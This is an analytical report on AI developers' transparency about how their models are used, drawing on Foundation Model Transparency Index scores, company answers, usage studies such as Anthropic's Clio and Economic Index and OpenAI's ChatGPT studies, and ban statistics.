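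Writing a report made no visible difference to the largest companies' scores on downstream use. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own and together earned 6 of 48 possible points on usage data and impact, or 12.5%. The six companies that did not write one earned 9 of 72, also 12.5%, even though the team had to piece together their answers from websites and other public documents. The four large companies had several weeks, sample answers to follow and their own staff to ask, so missing paperwork can't explain their low scores.

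Only 9 questions were unchanged in 2025, so particular disclosures are hard to follow over time. The question about geography is the best remaining test of disclosure about downstream use. No company gave figures by country in 2023, but at least Anthropic and Writer received the point in 2025. Anthropic received it for a report published in September 2025, while companies were still discussing their provisional scores with the Index team. This is progress on one question, although nothing indicates that Anthropic published the report because of the Index.

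The average score for usage policy rose from 44% in 2023 to 69% in 2025, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the questions differed. Individual companies that stopped disclosing something provide firmer evidence of change. Meta, for example, described the categories of harmful output it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

Wan and colleagues list five examples of such losses in a table: AI21 Labs on the size of its training data, OpenAI on its supplier of computing power, Amazon on how it labels and retires versions of its models, Meta on its training hardware, and Mistral on open weights. None of the five is about use, which is unsurprising because companies had disclosed almost nothing about use that they could withdraw.

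### Whether scoring led to disclosure

Scoring led companies to release new information in 2024, on an average of 16.6 questions each. The average score was 21 points higher than in 2023, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to these releases. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points.

Very little of the new information seems to have concerned downstream use. Apart from usage policies, most of it covered two upstream areas, the human labour behind training data and the computing power used for training. Several companies clarified that they did not use any such labour, and several published their hardware and the amount of computation for the first time. Companies also explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. Wan and colleagues mention no similar release of figures on customers,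 sectors or volume.

The difference is probably due to commercial risk. A company can explain its rules without revealing anything about its business, and the explanation may even help if it later has to close someone's account. A list of its five largest customers would help competitors' sales teams. But companies did release figures on computing power, which some of them treat as a trade secret, so commercial sensitivity doesn't always prevent disclosure.

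Security is another sensitive area where scoring companies against a clear criterion seems to have led some to disclose what they had kept private. An audit of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed their measures for the first time because of the Index.

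The same pressure has had less effect on disclosure about use. Downstream questions account for 11 of the 16 points that Writer gained between 2024 and 2025 and 13 of the 31 that IBM gained. But six of IBM's downstream points came from answers that contained no information about use, and the 2024 rules would have given it few if any of those six. The new rule led IBM to state what it says it cannot see, which has some value, but it produced no usage figures.

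The large developers may have no reason to disclose more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five finished near the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. A developer can reach the middle fairly easily without disclosing much about use. OpenAI, for example, has full marks for downstream mitigations and three of five points for its acceptable use policy, but two of 12 for usage data and impact.

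Developers sometimes stop disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The clearest example in the downstream domain is OpenAI's account of how it enforces its usage policy.

For the 2024 edition, OpenAI relied on a detailed description in the GPT-4 system card, the document it published about the model's testing and safeguards. Automated classifiers flagged content that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material. Users who repeatedly broke the rules could get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also investigated unusual API traffic to find new kinds of abuse.

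By 2025, OpenAI's flagship model was o3. On enforcement, Wan and colleagues could quote only a line from its system card saying that the model can refuse to use the image generation tool when a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. That line describes how the model handles a single request but doesn't explain how OpenAI finds people who break the rules or what it does about them, and OpenAI lost the point.

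The staff who documented OpenAI's newer model probably left the explanation out, and the staff who prepared the company's report for the Index didn't put it back. This is more likely than OpenAI having stopped enforcing its policy. The company can't have lacked the information, and confidentiality is a weak reason to omit a process it had already described in public. OpenAI could presumably have kept the point by updating the old paragraph and pasting it into its report.

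## What companies say when they do not answer

Companies often wrote something even on questions where they gave no figures, and their wording is the most direct evidence of whether they lacked the information or withheld it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 company reports. The companies had an interest in looking open, and the scorers had to take their word. One way to test the reports is to compare a company's answers with each other and with other companies' answers on the same subject.

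Companies give very different reasons, or none, for not answering the 12 questions about usage data and impact. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says on eight of them that it does not disclose the information, and it never says why. In CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, nine of the 12 answers are just "Not disclosed". In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says on seven that it has no access to the data. In CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer answers three with "No disclosure to company", which presumably means that customers and cloud companies don't pass the information on to Writer.

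Anthropic answered four of the 12 questions about use by saying that it could not disclose the information. For more than a dozen other questions, many about training data, Stanford CRFM records Anthropic as saying that the information is proprietary and that it wants to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Anthropic didn't give that reason for any of the 12.

### Four reasons for a blank

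A developer may leave an answer blank because it never measured something, because another party holds the information, because a contract forbids publishing it, or because it has the information and declines to share it. The company reports contain a fairly clear example of each.

| Reason | Example | Why it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured | IBM has no sample of Granite prompts sorted by task | Under its terms for watsonx.ai, IBM does not monitor or log what customers type |
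| Another party holds it | IBM has no country figures for Granite downloads | Other organisations, such as Hugging Face and Ollama, run the download sites |
| A contract forbids disclosure | IBM does not say what it pays Webhose, which licenses data to it | IBM cites contractual terms that prohibit publication |
| The developer has it and declines | Amazon gives no figure for use of its own Nova website | Amazon says its Nova developers receive usage data from that site |

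IBM gave the same two-sentence answer to the questions about volume of use and types of task, although it may have had data on one but not the other. It probably never measured types of task, because a person or software has to read prompts to sort them by task, and IBM says it keeps no record of prompts. But it ranked channels by tokens, which suggests that it had some measure of volume.

Another part of the same company may hold the information. Amazon says that Bedrock usage data is "not available to Nova developers", but Amazon owns Bedrock. IBM wrote that "we know who our clients are" but that contractual terms are confidential and "we would not have access to that information". The second "we" seems to mean the team that makes the Granite models, since somebody at IBM must be able to read IBM's contracts. Keeping customers' data from the people who build a model is a sensible way to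 protect privacy, but it doesn't explain why the company as a whole couldn't publish a monthly total.

The clearest case of a contract forbidding disclosure concerns what IBM pays for training data. On downstream use, the nearest equivalent is IBM's statement that it needs customers' consent before sharing details of government contracts. Anthropic's use of the word "cannot" could indicate a similar restriction, but Anthropic cites no contract.

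A confidentiality clause would also explain only some of Anthropic's four blanks. It could well stop Anthropic from naming its largest business customers or government contracts. But Anthropic gave the same answer when the Index team asked how many people use its products and how usage divides between individuals and organisations. Neither figure identifies a customer. Unless some other legal constraint applies, Anthropic has probably chosen not to disclose these figures, even though it says it "cannot".

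A developer whose contracts forbid naming customers can usually still disclose something about them. The scorers gave Writer the point for describing its five largest business customers as a global beauty brand, two global financial services companies, a global consulting company and a global insurance company. Readers can learn from this that finance and insurance companies depend on Writer's model, though not which ones.

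On a related question about user feedback, OpenAI said that it does not publish a summary of the feedback it receives. In the same answer, it quoted its own account of a product problem, which mentions that internal tests use aggregate figures on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI therefore had at least some of the summary and kept it private.

### Google and the problem of measurement

Google gave the most elaborate reason for not reporting the amount of usage. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it says that its "complex and varied product portfolio" makes it hard to use the same metric for every product. It then says that in 2025 it was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month across its products and APIs, up from 9.7 trillion in early 2024. It also reports that the Gemini app had over 400 million monthly users in 2025 and that over 7 million software developers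 were building with Gemini.

The scorers gave Google no point because it had not reported usage for each product by a common metric. IBM got the point for saying that it had no usage data, although Google had disclosed far more about how much people use its models.

Google's explanation isn't very convincing. To reach a total of 480 trillion, it must have added up its products' traffic in a common unit, tokens. It listed only three channels for its flagship model: the Gemini app and two services for software developers. It could presumably have given a token count for each.

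The point about comparability has some merit. The Index asks for queries, and a question typed into an app is very different from a request that a company's software sends thousands of times an hour. Google also objected to ranking its channels, saying that a consumer app and a business service have audiences of very different sizes. These are good reasons to attach a warning to the figures, but they don't suggest that Google lacked the figures.

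On other questions, Google simply said it was declining to answer. It does not publish a classification of what people use Gemini for, and it cited business confidentiality as its reason for withholding metrics on its products.

### Blanks that are hard to classify

Any of the four explanations could apply to OpenAI's nine blanks, but OpenAI almost certainly had some of the missing numbers and declined to give them. It runs ChatGPT, so it can count its monthly users, and it bills its business customers, so it can rank them by revenue. It is harder to say whether OpenAI knew which outside products used o3 the most. It could see which API accounts sent the most requests, but one account may serve several products.

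Google's answer on geography is ambiguous because it does not say whether the company had figures by country. Google said where Gemini 2.5 Pro was available and added that it did not have a monthly dashboard. It seems to have been responding to the Index team's sample answer for this question, which describes a public dashboard with monthly updates. Google probably did have figures by country, because it says elsewhere in its report that it may release models in some countries before others and test its safeguards as it expands.

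Google also misread the question about which channels give it usage data, answering that its cloud customers can see data on their own usage. Google lost the point, but its answer shows that it collects such data.

Anthropic's entry for the amount of usage reads "No information found". The Index team prepared Anthropic's report, so this probably means that the team found nothing, not that Anthropic refused to answer.

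Writer says that it enforces its acceptable use policy but does not currently publish a report on enforcement. IBM says that it does not disclose enforcement statistics. IBM may have few statistics to report, though both answers suggest that numbers exist. Its description of enforcement mentions suspension after violations and customers reporting their own high-risk activity. A company that doesn't log prompts and relies on customers to report themselves is unlikely to discover many violations.

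### The argument that developers do not know

The argument from ignorance has force because some developers choose to see very little of how customers use their models. Business customers often send a model contracts, medical records or unreleased code, and they want assurance that the developer won't read them. IBM sells this privacy as part of watsonx.ai. It promises customers that it does not log what they send or what the model returns, and that it stores neither unless the customer saves it.

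Developers that run large consumer services make similar promises for part of their business. OpenAI lets customers of eligible API services request that it retain none of their data. Amazon uses only software to check Bedrock traffic for abuse, and says no human reviews or has access to customers' inputs or the model's responses. A developer may therefore know a great deal about how people use its chatbot but much less about how a bank uses the same model.

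Deployers have no general duty to fill this gap, and few seem to. Writer says it sees how customers have set up its system mainly when its staff help them configure an agent. The staff get temporary access for that job and don't collect data for metrics. IBM says it has no metrics on Granite's use in outside products, but its marketing staff separately ask clients for public case studies, which is how it can report that the US Open produced 220% more match reports with Granite. These companies seem to learn about the end use of their models largely through anecdotes.

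The claims about cloud resale are the best supported, because two companies independently described the same service. Writer, which sells its Palmyra X5 model through Amazon's Bedrock, says it generally cannot see how Bedrock customers use the model, beyond broad data on types of use and some analytics. Amazon says that even the developers of its own Nova models get no usage data from Bedrock, which makes Writer's claim easy to believe.

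Downloaded weights are the hardest case, because the developer can't see how people use them. Three of IBM's five main channels for Granite are Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio, which distribute the model's files. Once people have the files, they can pass them on, and under the Index's definition of a distribution channel, new channels may arise without the developer's knowledge.

People use IBM's Granite on IBM's cloud platform, through IBM software on their own premises, through Replicate, and by downloading it. If IBM published usage figures for its cloud platform alone, readers might mistake a small part of Granite's use for the whole. A developer in this position can reasonably say that it doesn't know how much people use its model.

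The argument covers fewer questions than it first appears to, though. For at least six of the 12, a developer can find much of the answer in its own accounts and invoices:

- how much people use the channels it runs itself
- which of its own products use the model
- how many people use those products
- how revenue divides between individuals and organisations
- which businesses pay it the most
- which government contracts are worth the most

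None of these six indicators requires anyone to read a prompt. Amazon scored on none of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic each scored on one, the list of their own products. Writer scored on four by reporting about 40,000 monthly users of its platform, saying that about 75% of usage came from enterprises, listing its own products and describing its largest customers. Writer is much smaller than the other three companies, so they could produce these figures too.

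Writer said it had no information on the amount of usage, but it could probably have given a rough number for one of its two channels, its own API. Elsewhere in its report, it says that its API gateway limits the rate of requests, which it could hardly do without counting them. It also describes usage in the business settings where customers mainly use the model as "authenticated and logged", though the logs may belong to those customers and Writer may not have kept monthly totals.

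### The argument that developers choose

Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation between companies to choice, because the scores range so widely. Stanford HAI likewise describes the differences in scores as differences in how far companies "prioritize transparency".

Companies with similar businesses can differ in what they disclose about downstream use. OpenAI and Anthropic both run a popular chatbot and sell access through an API. Anthropic published data on the tasks people use Claude for, the countries they live in and the number of accounts it had banned, while OpenAI left all three questions blank. Amazon and Writer both offer their models on Bedrock and also run a service of their own. Writer disclosed how many people used its platform, while Amazon said that it does not disclose such figures. The method of distribution does not explain the difference in either pair.

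The scores are weaker evidence because Writer, like IBM, earned points for answers that contain no information about use. Five companies' answers to all 12 questions show how much this matters.

| Company | Points on the 12 questions | Points for answers with no information about use | Remaining points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| IBM | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
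| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without those points, the gap between the top and bottom company falls from ten points to five. About half of the apparent difference in openness among these five companies therefore comes from the credit Writer and IBM received for saying they lacked the information or could not share it. The best explanation for the other half seems to be the companies' own choices about what to disclose.

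One of the five points that drop out is Writer's point for geography. Writer's whole answer was "No disclosure to company", so Anthropic was the only one of these five companies to earn that point by giving figures by country.

The scorers also treated similar answers differently. When asked which channels gave them usage data, Writer and OpenAI both wrote "Not disclosed", but only Writer got the point. The scorers noted beside Writer's answer that the company "acknowledges no disclosure", and they put the same note beside several of Amazon's answers that scored zero. They may have read Writer's short answers in light of its later statement that it could see little of its customers' use, but they don't mention this in their published reasons. Writer would still have 67 points overall without the five in the table, so the decision has little effect on the ranking, but it makes the usage scores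 a poor measure of what each company told the public.

Asked about government contracts, the AI company Writer said it had an insignificant number of government users, from US states and from governments outside the US. It scored zero, partly because it gave no reason for leaving out the details. IBM gave no details but got the point, because it explained that it needed its customers' consent to share them.

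A company's choices also affect what it knows. Amazon decided what information Nova's developers receive from Bedrock, just as IBM wrote its own terms for watsonx.ai. Limiting this information is sometimes right, since logging hospital prompts to fill in a transparency report would leave patients worse off. But it is hard to cite privacy as a reason for lacking a monthly count of requests.

### Reasons for staying out

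Most of the companies that the Index team contacted in 2025 did not write a report. Anthropic also left the report to the Index team, but it evidently commented on many of the questions. Its comments suggest some reasons why a company might not want to write a report, and several dispute whether the information is worth publishing.

When asked about the main products that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic replied that it could not share their usage and that it was "unclear how this relates to AI safety". It objected to listing the sources of its licensed data, saying that this doesn't necessarily make development more responsible. It also said that its usage policy does not vary by region and that it should not have to say so explicitly, and the index gave it the point for that answer.

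The longest comment is an argument against announcing security incidents, on the grounds that doing so would show attackers where the company was weak and force security staff to spend their time reassuring frantic customers who wanted to know whether they were affected. This is a serious argument about security, but it doesn't apply to disclosing how many people use a chatbot.

Anthropic made these objections to particular questions, so they don't establish why it or any other company chose not to write a report. They do show that a company can disagree with the Index team about what the public needs to know, as well as worry about secrets or the work involved. The objection about AI safety seems misplaced for questions on use, because the Index team asks those questions for broader reasons, such as showing which sectors depend on a model. A hospital that relies on Claude has an interest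 in that information whether or not it counts as safety.

### What the answers cannot settle

The company reports do not show who at each company knew what. The people who filled them in may have worked mainly from public documents. OpenAI's answers quote its own policies and blog posts. Several of IBM's links to its own terms include a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it supplies, so someone probably used ChatGPT to look up those terms. A person working this way can only report that the public documents contain no figure. To find out whether the figure exists, they would have to ask the staff who handle billing or run the servers.

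The Index team also didn't ask what developers had done to obtain missing information, so readers can't tell whether AWS refused to give Writer a monthly total or Writer never asked for one.

Claims of ignorance can also go out of date. The answers about Bedrock describe 2025, before AWS's newer arrangement, which passes customers' data to developers if the customers agree. A developer can no longer give Writer's answer about customers who have since agreed to share their data.

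## What developers' own usage studies reveal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published studies of how people use AI. These studies are a useful check on the blanks in the company reports, because a company that publishes a statistic about its users must have been able to measure it. A missing statistic doesn't show that the company couldn't measure it, since the company may have measured much more than it published.

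### How Clio sorts a million conversations

Anthropic's studies depend on Clio, a system that uses Claude instead of people to read and sort conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied the system to a random sample of a million conversations from about a week of traffic on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They excluded business customers, including everyone who used Claude through the API.

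Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation such as its length, language or task. Ordinary software can count the messages. To find the task, a small version of Claude summarizes the conversation in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.

Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into k groups by placing k centre points and assigning each embedding to the nearest one. Tamkin and colleagues keep k secret because someone planning coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

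A larger version of Claude names each group. It reads 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, then describes what sets the group apart. A big sample produces thousands of groups, so Claude also arranges them into a hierarchy of broader headings.

In one of the paper's examples, taken from a public dataset, a person asked for a caption for a video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. Clio grouped this with other requests for social media captions, under the broader heading of social media content, which was itself under digital marketing. An analyst can see that people use AI to write captions, but not who asked or for which business.

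Clio removes such details. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final Claude model then deletes any remaining descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a 15-person business. When they tested 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and they found none in the finished descriptions. An AI model also did the checking in this test, though it had correctly classified 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples.

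To check accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Conversations written to fit a topic are probably tidier than what real users type, but the researchers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there. Errors of that size matter little for estimating roughly what share of people ask for help with code.

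Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of the million conversations, and writing, research and education accounted for 6–10% each. The thousands of narrower groups included people modelling traffic flow and people who wanted Claude to run a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elder care.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this analysis costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about $500 for the full million, so expense can't be much of a reason for a large developer not to know what people use its chatbot for.

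Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse. When it does, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit so that a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to the accounts behind it. These runs cover some of the API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic, but the paper reports no results from that traffic. By 2024, Anthropic could therefore link a type of request to a particular account on at least part of its own API.

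### The Anthropic Economic Index

Since February 2025 Anthropic has used Clio for a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. For the first report, the company took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work, according to *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025). Anthropic (2026) published the newest edition in June.

Anthropic links conversations to the economy by classifying the task in each one and mapping it to the occupation that typically performs it. A florist's request for help coding her shop's website would presumably count under web developers. Anthropic can then use government wage figures for each occupation to compare how Claude handles well-paid and badly paid work.

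For the June edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which can show hourly patterns. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. local time, at 2.3 times their average rate. Tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also began to classify what each conversation produces. In the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance.

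Anthropic charts recipe requests by the hour, so it could surely count all requests by the month, but the June edition contains no total. The omission is most noticeable in the part about tokens. Work conversations that map to marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those that map to editors' tasks. Anthropic needs each conversation's token count to calculate this, but it publishes the figures only as ratios to an overall average or median.

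The figures on countries have the same property. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced a measure that compares each country's use of Claude.ai with its working-age population:

usage index = country's share of Claude.ai use ÷ country's share of working-age population

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, and richer countries generally scored higher. If everyone sent twice as many messages, every score would stay the same, so readers cannot calculate the amount of use from the scores.

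These figures covered more than 150 countries. Nine months earlier, Tamkin and colleagues had written that Clio did not support analysis by geography and listed this among its protections against misuse. Anthropic evidently found what it considered a safe way to report on countries. A company can therefore later revisit a limit that it describes as part of its privacy design.

The September 2025 edition was also the first to include API customers. Anthropic found that these customers were much more likely than consumers to hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it together. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai, and that API use had become more concentrated in a few tasks.

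The API figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they leave out business use of Claude through a cloud company's resale service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The omission fits what Writer and Amazon told the Index team about how little developers learn from Bedrock, though Anthropic could also have excluded the traffic for contractual reasons. Either way, the Economic Index can't describe business use of Claude as a whole.

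### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

OpenAI's main study came out in 2025 as a working paper by its own economists and David Deming of Harvard. The company's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. Automated tools classified the conversations, and no researcher read any messages. The study covered only consumer plans.

About three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. OpenAI also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Users sought information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task in 40%, and expressed views or feelings, or played, in the remaining 11%. Around 30% of use was for work. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

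OpenAI now updates these figures regularly under the name Signals. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Anyone can download the data under an open licence (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, 2026).

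In August 2026 OpenAI added data for individual countries, described in *From asking to doing* (2026). The data rank countries by messages per person and give the share of messages on each kind of task. Images and other media, for example, account for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. To rank countries, OpenAI needs at least an estimate of the messages per person in each, but its maps show the ranks and not the estimates.

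OpenAI left the Index's question about geography blank in 2025. But its study that year reported that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. That comparison requires figures by country, so OpenAI either had the information or could easily have produced it. The same is true of the number of people who use its products, for which the Index also gave it no point. The announcement of the 2025 study reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, and by August 2026 OpenAI was writing of more than a billion people.

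OpenAI reports on business customers separately and counted more than a million of them (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT had over seven million workplace seats by then, according to Tech Edition's *Enterprise AI adoption accelerates as organisations deepen workflow integration*, and weekly messages from enterprise users had grown eightfold since November 2024. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell how many messages that is. The industry breakdown in OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also lacks a starting figure. Typical firms used 1.9 to 2.8 times as many tokens as a year earlier, depending on the industry.

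OpenAI also offers its enterprise customers a comparison with the heaviest users, which it could hardly produce without figures on individual firms. Those figures would give it most of what it needs to rank the top industries by their use of its models.

### Microsoft's view from the operating system

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 Index, but it publishes its own usage research. In an early study, *The use of generative search engines for knowledge work and complex tasks* (2024), Suri, Counts and colleagues sorted 80,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot into 25 broad categories of use, according to Tamkin and colleagues' review of earlier work.

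Microsoft's reports on AI diffusion estimate what share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country use AI, whichever company makes it. Microsoft can attempt this because so many computers run Windows. It uses anonymised software records from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices, as Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains.

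Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI adoption at 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, with 33.0% in the United States, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告* (2026). Adoption averaged 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) notes that the second-quarter report covers 147 economies.

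This measure has large gaps. It covers selected websites and apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but not AI features inside other software (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). Someone who uses AI only through a company's internal system isn't counted. Data for Russia, Iran and parts of China are thin, and the estimates for some countries are regional averages.

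The result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's. The world has a little over five billion people of working age, and 18.8% of them is about a billion, roughly what OpenAI reports for ChatGPT alone. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI may count users outside the age range or over a longer period, but neither company publishes enough for an outsider to reconcile them.

### Measured against the Index's questions

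The table compares what the studies report with five things the Index has asked about. "Share only" means a study gives proportions, ranks or growth rates without totals.

| Study | Sector | Geography | Volume | Number of applications | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio paper | Untouched (tasks only) | Untouched (languages only) | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Share only, by occupation | Share only | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
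| OpenAI on consumers | Untouched (tasks only) | Share only | Users answered, messages untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| OpenAI on businesses | Share only, as growth | Share only, as growth | Customers and seats answered, messages share only | Untouched | A total, but no list |
| Microsoft on diffusion | Untouched | Answered, for all AI tools together | Share only, of people | Untouched | Untouched |

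Companies publish much more about geography than about anything else in the table. Governments and newspapers are interested in maps of adoption, and competitors learn relatively little from them, especially when they show ranks. Readers can convert only Microsoft's percentages into rough numbers of people, and those percentages don't show which developer's model those people use.

The data in the column on sectors are weaker than they look. Anthropic's method sorts use by occupation rather than industry, so it would treat accountants at a hospital, a shipyard and an accounting firm alike. OpenAI does have figures by industry, but they are growth rates, which can't show which industry depends on its models most. An industry where use grew from almost nothing could easily have the highest growth rate and still use the models less than any other.

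None of the studies counts applications, partly because they start from the wrong kind of record.

### Seeing a task and knowing an application

For the clinic's scheduling tool, suppose the software firm buys access directly from the developer, which runs a system like Clio on its API traffic. The system puts the patient's request in a category such as "reschedule medical appointments". That task might then map to medical secretaries, whose wages are in the middle of the scale.

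Suppose that requests from clinic scheduling tools make up 0.5% of a developer's API traffic. They could all come from one tool used by 3,000 clinics, or from 300 tools used by ten clinics each. A faulty update to one tool could disrupt all 3,000 clinics in the first case but only ten in the second. That difference matters to anyone worried about dependence on a model, but the developer would publish 0.5% in both cases.

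The task also doesn't identify the people involved. In the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than management, and acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests. If the task is a poor guide to the user's job, it is even less useful for identifying who is affected by the answer. The survey isn't representative of all users, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

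The outcome for the patient with chest pain is even harder to learn from usage data. A classifier might record that someone moved an appointment, and a more careful one might flag the symptom, but neither could show whether she saw a doctor in time. Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's fundamental limits that it analyses conversations, not what people do afterwards.

Clio's privacy rules make the application even harder to see. The first step removes proper nouns, which would normally include the name of the software firm's product. A later step deletes descriptions that could identify a small organisation, such as a six-doctor clinic. By design, these steps remove the details that a register of applications would need.

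But the developer also has its billing records and the software firm's standing instructions to the model. It could start a rough count of applications by counting the accounts behind each type of task, leaving out types with only a few accounts. The count would be imprecise, because accounts don't correspond one to one with products, and it would cover only direct API customers. Anthropic's safety work suggests that it can already link these customers' requests to their accounts, but it may well have no reason to spend staff time on a count that nobody requires.

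### Privacy, competition and choice

In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic says it publishes only general patterns to protect individual privacy and customer confidentiality. These are good reasons not to publish conversations, or even detailed summaries. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal mathematical guarantees of privacy are hard to give for a system that produces rich descriptions in words. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), outside researchers later studied how to extract private information from such summaries.

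These reasons also apply to named customers, and in a small industry even an anonymous entry could identify a business. They don't apply to totals, which identify nobody, so competition is the more likely reason for withholding those. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic list competitive pressure separately from privacy among the reasons why developers don't release usage data. They add that even their list of common uses could harm Anthropic commercially. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it anyway. Publishing shares without totals looks like the compromise, since it lets the public see what people do with Claude without revealing to competitors how big the business is.

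Companies also decide when to publish their figures and how to present them. OpenAI's dataset goes back to July 2024, but the company published figures for individual countries two years later, in an announcement that the gap between countries was closing. Its reports on business use advise firms to catch up with the heaviest users, which would mean buying more from OpenAI. These choices don't make the numbers wrong, but a company can stop publishing a series when the trend becomes unflattering, and an outsider would have trouble telling that from an ordinary change of plan.

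Each company also defines its own categories. OpenAI classed about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use in 2025 as unrelated to work. Anthropic classed about 35% of conversations in its chatbot and Cowork as personal on weekdays in 2026, and just under 50% at weekends. Claude may have more professional users, but the gap could also arise because Anthropic has a separate category for coursework and the two studies cover different years and products. To show how much of the difference is real, both companies would need to sort the same conversations.

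One remedy is to let outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic (2026) tried this in the spring with three research groups: one at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations, using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This finding is more relevant to the Index's original impact questions than most of what Anthropic had published itself.

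Anthropic concedes that studies by AI companies often answer the company's questions rather than the researchers'. It gave three research groups considerable freedom, including the right to publish unwelcome findings, but the work was slow and expensive. The analysis tool is sensitive to how a researcher words a question. Misleading categories are also hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the underlying conversations. The groups practised on a public set of conversations, but these were more casual than Claude's real traffic, so some questions that worked in the practice runs failed in the actual study.

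Even with this access, the researchers received only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. They could not have learned from these how many requests Claude handles or how many products send them. Anthropic also kept the right to review the results for confidential information, which might well include such totals.

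## What enforcement reports and legal duties bring out

Developers also publish figures about use for reasons unrelated to any ranking. Some report how many accounts they ban. European law requires some of them to count their users, and American securities law requires companies that want to sell shares to the public to describe their customers. Several of these figures at least partly answer questions that the same company had left blank for the Index.

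### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months, which earned it the Index's point for enforcement statistics. Its January update (Anthropic, 2026) covers late 2025, and its July update (Anthropic, 2026) covers early 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
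| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Child-safety disclosures | 5,005 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |

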